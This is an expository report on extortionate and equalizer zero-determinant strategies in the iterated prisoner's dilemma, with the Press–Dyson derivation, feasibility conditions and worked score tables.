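# Extortionate zero-determinant strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma: how they control the opponent's score and what they cost the player who uses them

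## The repeated game and strategies that remember one round

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, or defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players meet round after round and can respond to what happened before. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player of this version can use rules called extortionate zero-determinant strategies to fix how the two long-run scores are related. For every point her opponent gains above the score for mutual defection, she gains a fixed larger number, whatever he does.

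According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who are usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom may confess or stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperation because it helps the accomplice, while confessing counts as defection.

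### One round

Two players, X (she) and Y (he), each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the usual payoffs, X's first.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| X cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| X defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The general symbols for the payoffs are four letters: R (reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for mutual defection, T (temptation, 5) for defecting on a cooperator, and S (sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating with a defector. A two-letter code gives the outcome of a round with X's move first, so CD means that X cooperated and Y defected.

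If Y cooperates, X gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Y defects, X gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. X does better by defecting in both cases. The same is true for Y, so if both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both cooperated. Any payoffs ordered T > R > P > S lead to this result.

Most writers add a second condition, 2R > T + S. It ensures that players can't do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, a way out of the dilemma that Axelrod (1984) describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. With the usual payoffs, taking turns gives each player an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. If T is raised to 7, the average becomes 3.5 and alternation is better. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated games that meet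 the condition and games that don't, and found that large populations with enough mutation settled on alternation in the prisoner's dilemmas where it gave a higher payoff. The condition matters less for extortion than its wide use suggests. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, needed it only for their results on strategies that secure full cooperation, not for those on forcing a relation between the scores.

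### Many rounds

Repetition changes the game only if the players do not know which round is the last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because their choices cannot affect any later round. Both foresee this in round 99, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to round 1.

Theorists avoid this unravelling by giving the game some probability of continuing after each round, or by letting it run forever. In an endless game with positive payoffs every total is infinite, so scores are measured by the long-run average payoff per round, written s_X and s_Y for the two players. This average may never settle if, for example, a player cooperates for 10 rounds, defects for 100, cooperates for 1,000 and so on. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026)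 notes that it always settles when both players use the simple strategies described next. The endless game is also a good approximation to a long one, because as the probability of another round approaches 1, the expected average payoff approaches the same limit.

### Strategies as four numbers

Under a memory-one strategy, a player's probability of cooperating depends only on the outcome of the previous round. The four possible outcomes are CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first, so four probabilities, listed in that order, describe the strategy.

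| Strategy | Vector | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate whatever happened |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect whatever happened |
| Tit for tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 |
| Coin-tosser | (½, ½, ½, ½) | Ignore the past and toss a coin |

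The vector does not include the opening move, which must be stated separately where it matters. Tit for tat opens with cooperation, and in this report Pavlov does too.

In the endlessly repeated game, a longer memory gives a player no advantage against an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy. Suppose that X uses such a strategy while Y consults the last thousand rounds. X reacts in the same way to all histories that end in the same outcome. We can therefore average Y's probability of cooperating over all histories that end in CC, weighting each by how often it occurs, and do the same for the other three outcomes. These four averages define a memory-one strategy for Y, and Press and Dyson proved that it yields exactly the same scores as the original strategy. The averages also depend on X's strategy, so Y would have to recalculate them for each opponent.

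### From two strategies to two scores

Let X play (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) and Y play (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄). After mutual cooperation, X cooperates with probability p₁ and Y, independently, with probability q₁. The next outcome is therefore CC with probability p₁q₁, CD with probability p₁(1 − q₁), DC with probability (1 − p₁)q₁, and DD with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁). The probabilities after the other three outcomes have the same form, but Y's middle two entries switch places because each player lists their own move first. If X cooperated and Y defected, X sees CD and uses p₂, while Y sees DC and uses q₃.

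The outcomes thus form a Markov chain, a process in which the present state alone fixes the odds for the next one. Over many rounds each outcome takes up a certain share of the play. Call the shares v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄, for CC, CD, DC and DD. They follow from the requirement that one more step of the chain leaves them unchanged, and the scores follow from them:

s_X = 3v₁ + 0v₂ + 5v₃ + 1v₄

s_Y = 3v₁ + 5v₂ + 0v₃ + 1v₄

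As an example, let X play a forgiving version of tit for tat, (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓). She always cooperates after Y cooperates, and cooperates with probability ⅓ after Y defects. Y is the coin-tosser. The rows below give the probabilities for the next round.

| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| DC | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
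| DD | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Y cooperates in half of all rounds. X always cooperates after those rounds and cooperates with probability ⅓ after the rest, so she cooperates in ½ + ⅙ = ⅔ of all rounds. Y's coin toss is independent of X's current move, so CC and CD each occur in ⅓ of rounds, and DC and DD each in ⅙. The transition probabilities confirm the share for CC, which follows half of the rounds in which Y cooperated and a sixth of those in which he defected, giving ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅙ = ⅓. Weighting the payoffs by these shares gives X a score of 1 + 0 + ⅚ + ⅙ = 2 and Y a score of 1 + 5/3 + 0 + ⅙, or about 2.83.

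In this case the opening moves make no difference in the long run. They can matter for strategies made up of zeros and ones, as in Akin's example of tit for tat against itself in *The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both players open with C, they cooperate forever and score 3 each per round. If both open with D, they defect forever and score 1 each. If one opens with C and the other with D, each copies the other's last move, so the outcomes alternate between CD and DC and both players average 2.5. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) finds a single set of long-run shares for the vast majority of strategy pairs, and there is always exactly one when all eight probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

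### The possible pairs of scores

On a graph with s_X on the horizontal axis and s_Y on the vertical axis, constant mutual cooperation gives the point (3, 3) and constant mutual defection gives (1, 1). The point is (5, 0) if X always exploits Y and (0, 5) if Y always exploits X. Every other long-run result is an average of these four points, weighted by v₁ to v₄, so the possible pairs of scores fill the four-sided figure with those corners. Akin (2016), in *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that the figure has four sides only if P is less than the average of T and S. Here P is 1 and the average is 2.5. If P were larger than the average, (P, P) would fall inside the triangle formed by the other three points.

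Both players score the same on the diagonal from (1, 1) to (3, 3). How far their scores lie from it depends on how much more often one player defects alone than the other, because subtracting one score formula from the other gives s_Y − s_X = 5(v₂ − v₃). In the worked example, v₂ exceeds v₃ by 1/6, so Y scores 5/6 more than X.

Once X has fixed her strategy, Y can no longer reach every point in the figure. If she always defects, the result stays on the edge from (1, 1) to (5, 0), and if she always cooperates, it stays on the edge from (3, 3) to (0, 5). Tit for tat confines the result to the diagonal, since a player who copies the last move always defects alone about as often as her opponent does. Pavlov leaves Y more room. It yields (0.5, 3) against a player who always defects, (3, 3) against one who always cooperates, and (2.25, 2.25) against the coin-tosser, and no straight line passes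 through all three points. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) calls the set of score pairs that remain possible the "geometry" of a strategy. For most memory-one strategies this set has some width, and the zero-determinant strategies are those for which it is only part of a line.

### The guaranteed score

A player who always defects receives 5 when her opponent cooperates and 1 when he defects. If he cooperates in a fraction f of the rounds, she averages 1 + 4f. So either player can secure an average of at least P = 1 by always defecting, without knowing anything about the other.

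Neither player can guarantee an average score above 1. If Y always defects, X gets 1 in the rounds where she defects and 0 in those where she cooperates, so no strategy lifts her average above 1. P is therefore the maximin value of the game, the highest score that a player can guarantee. As Shulman (2012) observes in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, X also cannot force Y's score below 1, because he can always defect.

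### Three meanings of "cost"

A player can do badly with a strategy in three ways. She may score less than her opponent, less than P (which she could have guaranteed herself), or less than another strategy would have earned against the same opponent. The pairings below distinguish these three, with "best reply" meaning the highest score that any strategy could earn against that Y.

| X's strategy | Y's strategy | s_X | s_Y | Behind Y by | Below P by | Short of best reply by |
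|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Coin-tosser | 3 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Forgiving tit for tat | Coin-tosser | 2 | 2.83 | 0.83 | – | 1 |
| Always defect | Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 |
| Pavlov | Always defect | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If X scores below P, she also had a better reply available and is behind her opponent. Always defecting would have earned her at least P against the same opponent, and every point in the four-sided figure with s_X below 1 has s_Y above 1. But a player can have a better reply available without scoring below P or being behind. A player who always defects against tit for tat scores exactly P, level with her opponent, when cooperating would have earned her two more points a round.

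People tend to watch the gap between the two scores. Axelrod told his students to collect points as if each were worth a dollar and to ignore how the other player was doing. They compared scores anyway, defected to get ahead, and lowered each other's scores. He thought players should compare their score with what someone else could have earned "in your shoes". Tit for tat won both of his computer tournaments without outscoring its opponent in any match. Shulman similarly complained that people who first reacted to Press and Dyson's paper mistook winning a match for accumulating points. The gap does matter when success is relative, for example when two strategies compete to be copied and the one with the higher score spreads.

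Comparing X's strategy with others against "the same opponent" means holding Y's strategy fixed while letting his moves change. For example, tit for tat defects in every round after the first against a constant defector and never defects against a constant cooperator, but it is the same opponent in both cases. If Y learns as he plays, the comparison holds his learning rule fixed and considers what he would have learned to do if X had played differently.

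## How one player can force a linear relation between the two scores

### A program that kept crashing

William Press discovered zero-determinant strategies by accident. In an essay for Inference (2021), he recalls wondering in the last days of 2011 whether generous tit for tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, was the best memory-one strategy. He found no answer in the literature and wrote a program to look for one. Eight probabilities define a pair of memory-one strategies, so each pair is a point in an eight-dimensional cube. The program moved the point as each player tried to score more, searching for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

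Press ran the program a thousand times, and it crashed every time. Every crash occurred at a point on one four-dimensional hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in a space of more dimensions. He traced the crashes to the code's assumption that a player who changes strategy will change his own score. At those points the player's score stays the same, because the opponent's strategy has already fixed it.

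Press could find instances by computer but could not explain them, so he emailed the results to the mathematical physicist Freeman Dyson. A day later Dyson sent back the general algebra, which became the first seven equations of their paper. In a discussion on the website Edge, *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (Press and Dyson, 2012), Press admitted that he still did not know the answer to his original question. The game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak commented there that they had known of strategies that fix the opponent's payoff, but not of the much larger family that links the two players' payoffs.

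### The determinant argument

The algebra starts from the Markov chain that the two strategies define. Let M be the table of probabilities for moving from each outcome to the next. The long-run shares v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄) stay the same after one more step, so vM = v. If I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this is the same as v(M − I) = 0. The matrix M − I looks like this:

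| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) − 1 | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ − 1 | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) − 1 |

Each row adds up to zero, because the four probabilities in it sum to 1 and the diagonal takes 1 away. The columns are therefore not independent, and the matrix is singular, which means that its determinant is zero. (The determinant is a number computed from the entries of a square matrix. It is zero exactly when some column is a combination of the others.)

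Cramer's rule now gives the shares. Every square matrix has an adjugate, whose entries are, up to sign, the determinants of the blocks left after deleting one row and one column. The adjugate times the original matrix equals the determinant times I. The determinant of M − I is zero, so multiplying any row of its adjugate by M − I gives zero. This is the property that defines v, so each row must be a multiple of v. Press and Dyson take the fourth row. Its entries come from deleting the last column of M − I together with one row at a time, so, up to sign, v₁ is proportional to the determinant of the block without the CC row, v₂ to the determinant of the block without the CD row, and so on.

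Now take any four numbers f = (f₁, f₂, f₃, f₄), one for each outcome, such as X's payoffs. The weighted sum v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + v₃f₃ + v₄f₄ is then proportional to the determinant of M − I with f in place of its last column. Adding one column to another leaves a determinant unchanged. Adding the first column to the second and to the third produces the following:

| | First column | X's column | Y's column | Last column |
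|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ − 1 | p₁ − 1 | q₁ − 1 | f₁ |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂ − 1 | q₃ | f₂ |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃ | q₂ − 1 | f₃ |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄ | q₄ | f₄ |

The second column no longer contains Y's probabilities, because CC and CD are the two outcomes in which X cooperates, and their probabilities add up to the probability that she cooperates, whatever Y does. X alone therefore controls this column, just as Y alone controls the third.

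Write D(f) for this determinant, S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1) for the two players' payoffs, and 1 for the list (1, 1, 1, 1). Then s_X = D(S_X)/D(1) and s_Y = D(S_Y)/D(1), where the division removes the unknown factor of proportionality. A determinant is linear in its last column, so for any three numbers α, β and γ

αs_X + βs_Y + γ = D(αS_X + βS_Y + γ1) / D(1).

X can make the right-hand side vanish by choosing her four probabilities so that her column equals the last one:

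p₁ − 1 = 3α + 3β + γ

p₂ − 1 = 5β + γ

p₃ = 5α + γ

p₄ = α + β + γ

A determinant with two equal columns is zero, so αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0. The conditions that make the columns equal do not involve Y's probabilities.

Suppose that X wants to enforce s_X = 2s_Y − 2, so that X gains two points for each extra point Y gains. She can take α = 0.1, β = −0.2 and γ = 0.2, and the equations give the strategy (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1). If Y chooses each move by tossing a coin, the scores are about 2.29 for X and 2.15 for Y, which fits the relation.

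Three free numbers determine four probabilities, so most memory-one strategies do not satisfy the equations. Eliminating α, β and γ shows that, with the usual payoffs, a strategy satisfies them if and only if p₄ = 3(1 − p₁) + 2(p₂ + p₃ − 1). Tit for tat meets this condition because both sides are zero, but Pavlov does not, because the left side is 1 and the right side is −2.

The formula divides by D(1), which can be zero. Akin shows that the shares are unique only if M − I has rank 3, meaning that three of its columns are independent. When tit for tat plays itself, the rank is below 3, because the long-run result depends on the opening moves. Every D(f) is then zero, and the formula gives 0/0. The two players still score the same whatever the opening moves are, as tit for tat's relation s_X = s_Y requires.

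### A shorter proof

An appendix to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, gives a proof that avoids determinants and also covers this case. Akin calls the proof "remarkably simple" and builds his own theory on it.

Consider only how often X cooperates. In a given round let the four outcomes have probabilities v₁ to v₄, which may now differ from round to round. X cooperates in that round with probability v₁ + v₂. She cooperates in the next round with probability p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄, since that is what her strategy prescribes. The change from one round to the next is therefore

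(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄.

Add up these changes over N rounds. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving X's probability of cooperating at the end minus her probability at the start. That difference lies between −1 and 1 however long the game lasts, so the average change per round is at most 1/N in size and shrinks to zero. For the long-run shares, then,

(p₁ − 1)v₁ + (p₂ − 1)v₂ + p₃v₃ + p₄v₄ = 0.

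The four weights are the entries of X's column in the determinant, and Akin calls them the Press–Dyson vector. X's probabilities of switching from cooperation to defection are 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂, and her probabilities of switching back are p₃ and p₄. The equation means that the two kinds of switch are equally frequent over a long game, which must be true because she cannot stop cooperating twice without starting again in between.

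Every memory-one strategy forces such a balance. For Pavlov it is v₂ = v₄, meaning that X is exploited exactly as often as both players defect. This does not tie one score to the other, because v₁ and v₃ can still vary in ways that change the scores independently. A zero-determinant strategy is one whose weights equal αS_X + βS_Y + γ1, so the balance becomes αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0. X can enforce only one such relation. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (2020) shows that the number a player can enforce is at most one less than the number of moves available, and the prisoner's dilemma has two moves.

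The same sum also shows how quickly the relation takes hold. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) omits the final division by N and obtains a limit on the total deviation over any number of rounds. In one example, X holds Y's average score at 2, and Y's expected total after N rounds never differs from 2N by more than 3 points. For the strategy (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the expected sum of s_X − 2s_Y + 2 over any number of rounds stays within 10 points of zero. These limits apply to expected totals, and chance can push the totals in a single match outside them.

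Ueda's version also does not assume that long-run average scores exist. Suppose X plays tit for tat against an opponent who alternates between ever longer blocks of cooperation and defection, so that neither player's average settles. The players then have no long-run scores to relate, but their running totals still never differ by more than 5 points, the gap created by one unanswered defection.

### Why memory and speed do not free Y

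The short proof depends on Y only through the probabilities of the outcomes, and it places no condition on how he produces them. He may remember the last thousand rounds, follow a rule that no one could write down, or change his rule every round. He need not choose at the same time as X. If he saw her move first, he could exploit that knowledge, but the scores would still fall on her line. He could move them off it only if he knew her next random draw in advance, because her probability of cooperating after a given outcome would then no longer be the one she intended.

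Press and Dyson had more work to do because their determinant describes a Y with four fixed probabilities. For long memories, they used the averaging already described, which replaces Y's rule with a memory-one strategy that gives the same scores. They used a similar method for rapid changes, since Y might try to keep the chain from settling by changing his probabilities quickly. For each of the four outcomes, they averaged the probabilities of cooperating that Y used in the rounds after it. A fixed strategy made of these four averages has the same long-run shares as Y's changing play. X's relation holds against every fixed strategy, including this one, so it also holds against Y's changing play.

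*Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) accepts that Y cannot know these averages until the game is over, but the argument doesn't depend on Y being able to choose the simpler strategy. It requires only that some memory-one strategy would have led to the same play, even if nobody could identify it during the game.

The economist Drew Fudenberg told Press that the result was not very surprising. Nothing physical links one round to the next, so a player's only reason to take account of the past is that the opponent does. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) extends this by showing that if X responds only to Y's last n moves, Y has a best reply that depends only on his own last n moves and never randomises. This result applies to one match against a fixed strategy, and memory can still matter elsewhere. In the paper's simulations of evolving populations,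 players cooperated more when they could respond to the sequence of the co-player's last two or three moves than when they could respond only to the last one.

All of this requires X to keep her strategy fixed. If she changes it in response to Y, she has to judge his behaviour from averages that take many rounds to form, and he may be adjusting to her in the meantime. Press and Dyson therefore advise her to change her strategy only slowly.

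### Which relations are feasible

The four equations always have a solution, but it may include an impossible probability, such as 1.2 or −0.3. A strategy is feasible only if all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1. The first two entries of the Press–Dyson vector, p₁ − 1 and p₂ − 1, must therefore lie between −1 and 0, and the last two, p₃ and p₄, between 0 and 1.

Multiplying α, β and γ by the same small number shrinks the entries without changing the relation, so only their signs restrict which relations X can force. The sign of αs_X + βs_Y + γ in each outcome depends on which side of X's line the corresponding corner of the graph of possible scores lies on. The line must therefore separate the two corners where X cooperates, (3, 3) and (0, 5), from the two where she defects, (1, 1) and (5, 0), though corners may also lie on the line itself.

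For the relation s_X − 2s_Y + 2 = 0, the left-hand side is −1 after CC, −8 after CD, 7 after DC and 1 after DD. X can treat these numbers as entries in an account she wants to keep near zero. The balance falls when she cooperates and rises when she defects. With the strategy (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), her probability of switching moves is one tenth of the last entry's absolute value: 0.8 after CD, 0.7 after DC, and 0.1 after CC or DD.

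Ueda (2022), in *Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games*, proves this principle for any repeated game with finitely many moves to choose from. A player can use a zero-determinant strategy to hold a linear combination of payoffs at zero exactly when one of her moves never makes the combination negative and another never makes it positive, whatever the other players do. Rock-paper-scissors has no such pair of moves, so it has no zero-determinant strategies.

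X cannot fix her own score at a number K. To do so, the vertical line s_X = K would have to separate the corners of the graph where she cooperates from those where she defects. Her score is 3 or 0 at the corners where she cooperates and 5 or 1 where she defects, so no vertical line separates them. Press and Dyson reach the same conclusion from the equations, which require p₂ to be at least 1 and p₃ to be at most 0. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₄ = 0.1, for example, p₂ would have to be 1.2 and p₃ would have to be −0.3, which cannot be probabilities.

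X cannot fix her own score with any strategy, however long its memory. She averages at most 1 if Y always defects and at least 3 if he always cooperates, so no single score is possible in both cases. But Y's payoff is 3 or 5 when X cooperates and 0 or 1 when she defects, so she can fix his score anywhere from 1 to 3, which gives a horizontal line. She can also force sloping lines, including the extortionate ones, which pass through (1, 1).

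Akin showed that moving along a line that X can enforce never changes Y's score by more than it changes X's. Under tit for tat, both scores change equally. So when X forces a linear relation, Y's choices can change her score at least as much as his own.

Constant defection keeps the scores on a line, the edge from (1, 1) to (5, 0), but with the usual payoffs it does not solve the four equations. The strategy (⅓, 0, 0, 0) does solve them, and it enforces the same line because it soon settles into constant defection. Akin notes that always defecting and always cooperating both solve the equations when R + P = T + S. Writers generally use "zero-determinant" only for strategies that solve the equations.

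### The singular case

The only feasible strategy that solves the equations for a fixed own score is (1, 1, 0, 0), which Akin calls Repeat, but it does not fix X's score. All four entries of its Press–Dyson vector are zero, so the balance reduces to 0 = 0, which is true of any scores. X's column in the determinant is therefore all zeros, and every determinant, including D(1), vanishes. Because X always repeats her previous move, her opening move makes her either an unconditional cooperator or an unconditional defector, and Y can choose any point on the corresponding edge of the figure.

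Repeat matters because it lies at one end of every family of zero-determinant strategies. Both (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (⅞, 0, ⅞, ⅛) enforce the relation s_X = 2s_Y − 2, and the first is a mixture of four parts of the second to one part of Repeat. Adding more of Repeat doesn't change the line but makes X slower to respond. The limit on the total deviation is 8 points for (⅞, 0, ⅞, ⅛) and 10 for the mixture. If X used so much of Repeat that she hardly ever switched moves, the limit might be 1,000 points, and a match of a hundred rounds could end far from the line. If she used only Repeat, the deviation would have no limit and she would have no control over the relation between the scores. Responding slowly has another disadvantage when a game may end after any round, because the opening move then affects the final scores.

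### What Y still decides

X chooses only the line, and Y's behaviour determines where the pair of scores falls on that line, as the results for (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) illustrate.

| Y's strategy | s_X | s_Y |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0.89 | 1.44 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 |
| Coin-tosser | 2.29 | 2.15 |
| Pavlov | 2.32 | 2.16 |
| Always cooperate | 3.25 | 2.63 |

All five pairs satisfy s_X = 2s_Y − 2. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (Ueda and Fujita, 2025) reports a larger simulated test of the same kind, using a variant in which each player openly chooses a probability of cooperating every round. A strategy designed to hold Y's score at 2 played 1,000 randomly chosen opponents for 100,000 rounds each, and the pairs of scores lay along the line s_Y = 2.

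In the tit-for-tat row, Y also forces a linear relation between the scores. His strategy forces s_X = s_Y and X's forces s_X = 2s_Y − 2, so the scores must be (2, 2), the only point on both lines and one that neither player could have picked alone.

The first and last rows of the table give the two ends of the line. If Y wants as many points as possible, he will cooperate every time, which gives him 2.63 points a round and X 3.25, more than she would get from mutual cooperation. If he always defects instead, he lowers his own score by 1.18 points a round and X's by 2.36. She then scores less than he does, and less than the 1 point a round she could guarantee herself.

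## Fixing the opponent's score, and what that leaves for oneself

Against (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1), Y can lower X's score only by lowering his own. But if X makes her line horizontal, she holds s_Y at a number K, and Y can move her score up or down without changing his own. Researchers call these strategies equalizers because every opponent ends up with the same score, and *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* classes them as "mischief".

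### A result from 1997

In *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) gave a formula for strategies that fix the opponent's score and a short proof that they work. These strategies are one kind of zero-determinant strategy, a class that Press and Dyson wrote in 2012 they knew of no earlier work recognizing.

Boerlijst and colleagues also described a cruder method that needs no formula. X cooperates until Y's average so far rises above K, then defects until it falls below K, and repeats. If K lies between 1 and 3, each of her moves pushes his average in a known direction, because he gets at least 3 when she cooperates and at most 1 when she defects. This method requires X to keep a record of the whole match. They found it remarkable that a player who remembers only one round can achieve the same result by choosing the right probabilities of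 cooperating.

Their theorem covers any symmetric two-move game in which R and T are both higher than S and P. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, this includes Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The proof relies on the same cancelling sum that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund later used for zero-determinant strategies in general.

### The formulas and the range of K

To fix Y's score, X sets α = 0 in the general relation, which removes her own payoffs from it. Her column in the determinant, p̃ = (p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄), must then equal βS_Y + γ1:

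p₁ − 1 = βR + γ

p₂ − 1 = βT + γ

p₃ = βS + γ

p₄ = βP + γ

The relation is now βs_Y + γ = 0, so K = −γ/β. Subtracting the fourth equation from the first gives β = −(1 − p₁ + p₄)/(R − P), and the fourth then gives γ = p₄ − βP. Substituting these into the other equations produces Press and Dyson's formulas:

p₂ = [p₁(T − P) − (1 + p₄)(T − R)] / (R − P)

p₃ = [(1 − p₁)(P − S) + p₄(R − S)] / (R − P)

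s_Y = [(1 − p₁)P + p₄R] / (1 − p₁ + p₄)

X chooses p₁ and p₄, and these determine the other two probabilities. Y's score is a weighted average of P and R. The weight on P is 1 − p₁, the probability that X defects after mutual cooperation, and the weight on R is p₄, the probability that she cooperates after mutual defection. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₄ = 0.1, the weights are equal and Y's score is 2, halfway between 1 and 3. The formulas give p₂ = (3.6 − 2.2)/2 = 0.7 and p₃ = (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, so X's strategy is (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

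Boerlijst and colleagues wrote the strategy in terms of K and a positive number a, which equals −β:

(1 − a(R − K), 1 − a(T − K), a(K − S), a(K − P))

In this form, X's probability of switching moves is a times the distance between Y's last payoff and K. In the example, a is 0.1. After CD, Y has just received 5, which is 3 above K, so X switches to defection with probability 0.3. After DC, Y has just received 0, which is 2 below K, so X switches to cooperation with probability 0.2.

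The first probability is at most 1 only if K is at most R, and the last is at least 0 only if K is at least P. For any K between P and R, a small enough a keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1. A negative a would not extend the range, because K would then have to be at least T and at most S, which is impossible because T is greater than S. A more complicated strategy would not extend it either. X cannot hold Y's score below P, because Y can get at least P by always defecting, or above R, because Y gets at most R in any round if he always cooperates.

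At the top of the range, (1, ⅓, 1, ⅔) gives every opponent 3. Forgiving tit for tat, (1, ⅓, 1, ⅓), differs only in its last entry, but it does not fix Y's score, since it gives 2.83 to the coin-tosser and 3 to a constant cooperator. At the bottom of the range, (0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0) gives every opponent 1.

### How closely Y's score stays at K

The size of a does not affect K, but it determines how quickly X corrects Y's score. The 1997 proof shows that Y's expected total after N rounds differs from KN by 1/a times the fall in X's probability of cooperating between round 1 and round N + 1. That fall lies between −1 and 1, so the difference is never more than 1/a points. For (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), this limit is 10 points. The largest possible a for K = 2 is ⅓, which gives a limit of 3 points and the strategy Ueda used in the example already described, (⅔, 0, ⅔, ⅓).

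Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a much slower member of the same family, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), for which the limit is 100 points. If X opens by cooperating against a constant defector, the defector's expected average over the first 100 rounds is about 2.74 instead of 2. Against a constant cooperator, this strategy alternates between runs of cooperation that average 100 rounds and runs of defection that average 50. With (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the runs average 10 and 5 rounds, so the long-run scores are the same because the proportions are.

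If X opens with cooperation, her probability of cooperating can only fall from there, so any difference between Y's expected total and the target is in Y's favor. A constant defector who faces (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1), for example, collects about 7.5 points more over the whole match than he would at exactly 2 points a round. If X opens with defection, any difference is a shortfall for Y.

### What X earns

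The table gives the results of (0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1) against six opponents, with the three kinds of cost defined earlier.

| Y's strategy | s_X | s_Y | Behind Y by | Below P by | Short of best reply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 2 | – | – | 1.33 |
| Pavlov | 2.45 | 2 | – | – | 0.55 |
| Coin-tosser | 2.36 | 2 | – | – | 0.64 |
| Tit for tat | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1 |
| The same strategy | 2 | 2 | – | – | – |
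| Always defect | 0.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first and last rows are easy to check. If Y always cooperates, only CC and DC occur. X leaves CC with probability 0.1 and DC with probability 0.2, so she spends two thirds of the rounds in CC and one third in DC. Her average is 3 × ⅔ + 5 × ⅓ = 3.67. If Y always defects, only CD and DD occur. X leaves CD with probability 0.3 and DD with probability 0.1, so she spends a quarter of the rounds in CD, where she receives 0, and the rest in DD, where she receives 1. Her average is 0.75.

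Against Pavlov, the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD occur in 3/11, 2/11, 3/11 and 3/11 of the rounds, so X averages 27/11. Adami and Hintze obtained the same scores against Pavlov and the constant defector with their slower strategy. Against some other opponents, the speed affects X's score. If Y alternates between cooperation and defection regardless of what X does, X averages 2.39 with a = 0.1 and 2.56 with a = ⅓, while Y gets 2 in both cases.

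The graph of possible scores shows how far X's score can vary. Her strategy confines the result to the horizontal line s_Y = K. The left end of this line lies on the edge from (P, P) to (S, T), where Y always defects. Along that edge X loses P − S for every T − P that Y gains, so her lowest score is

P − (K − P)(P − S)/(T − P).

The right end lies on the edge from (R, R) to (T, S), where Y always cooperates. There X gains T − R for every R − S that Y loses, so her highest score is

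R + (R − K)(T − R)/(R − S).

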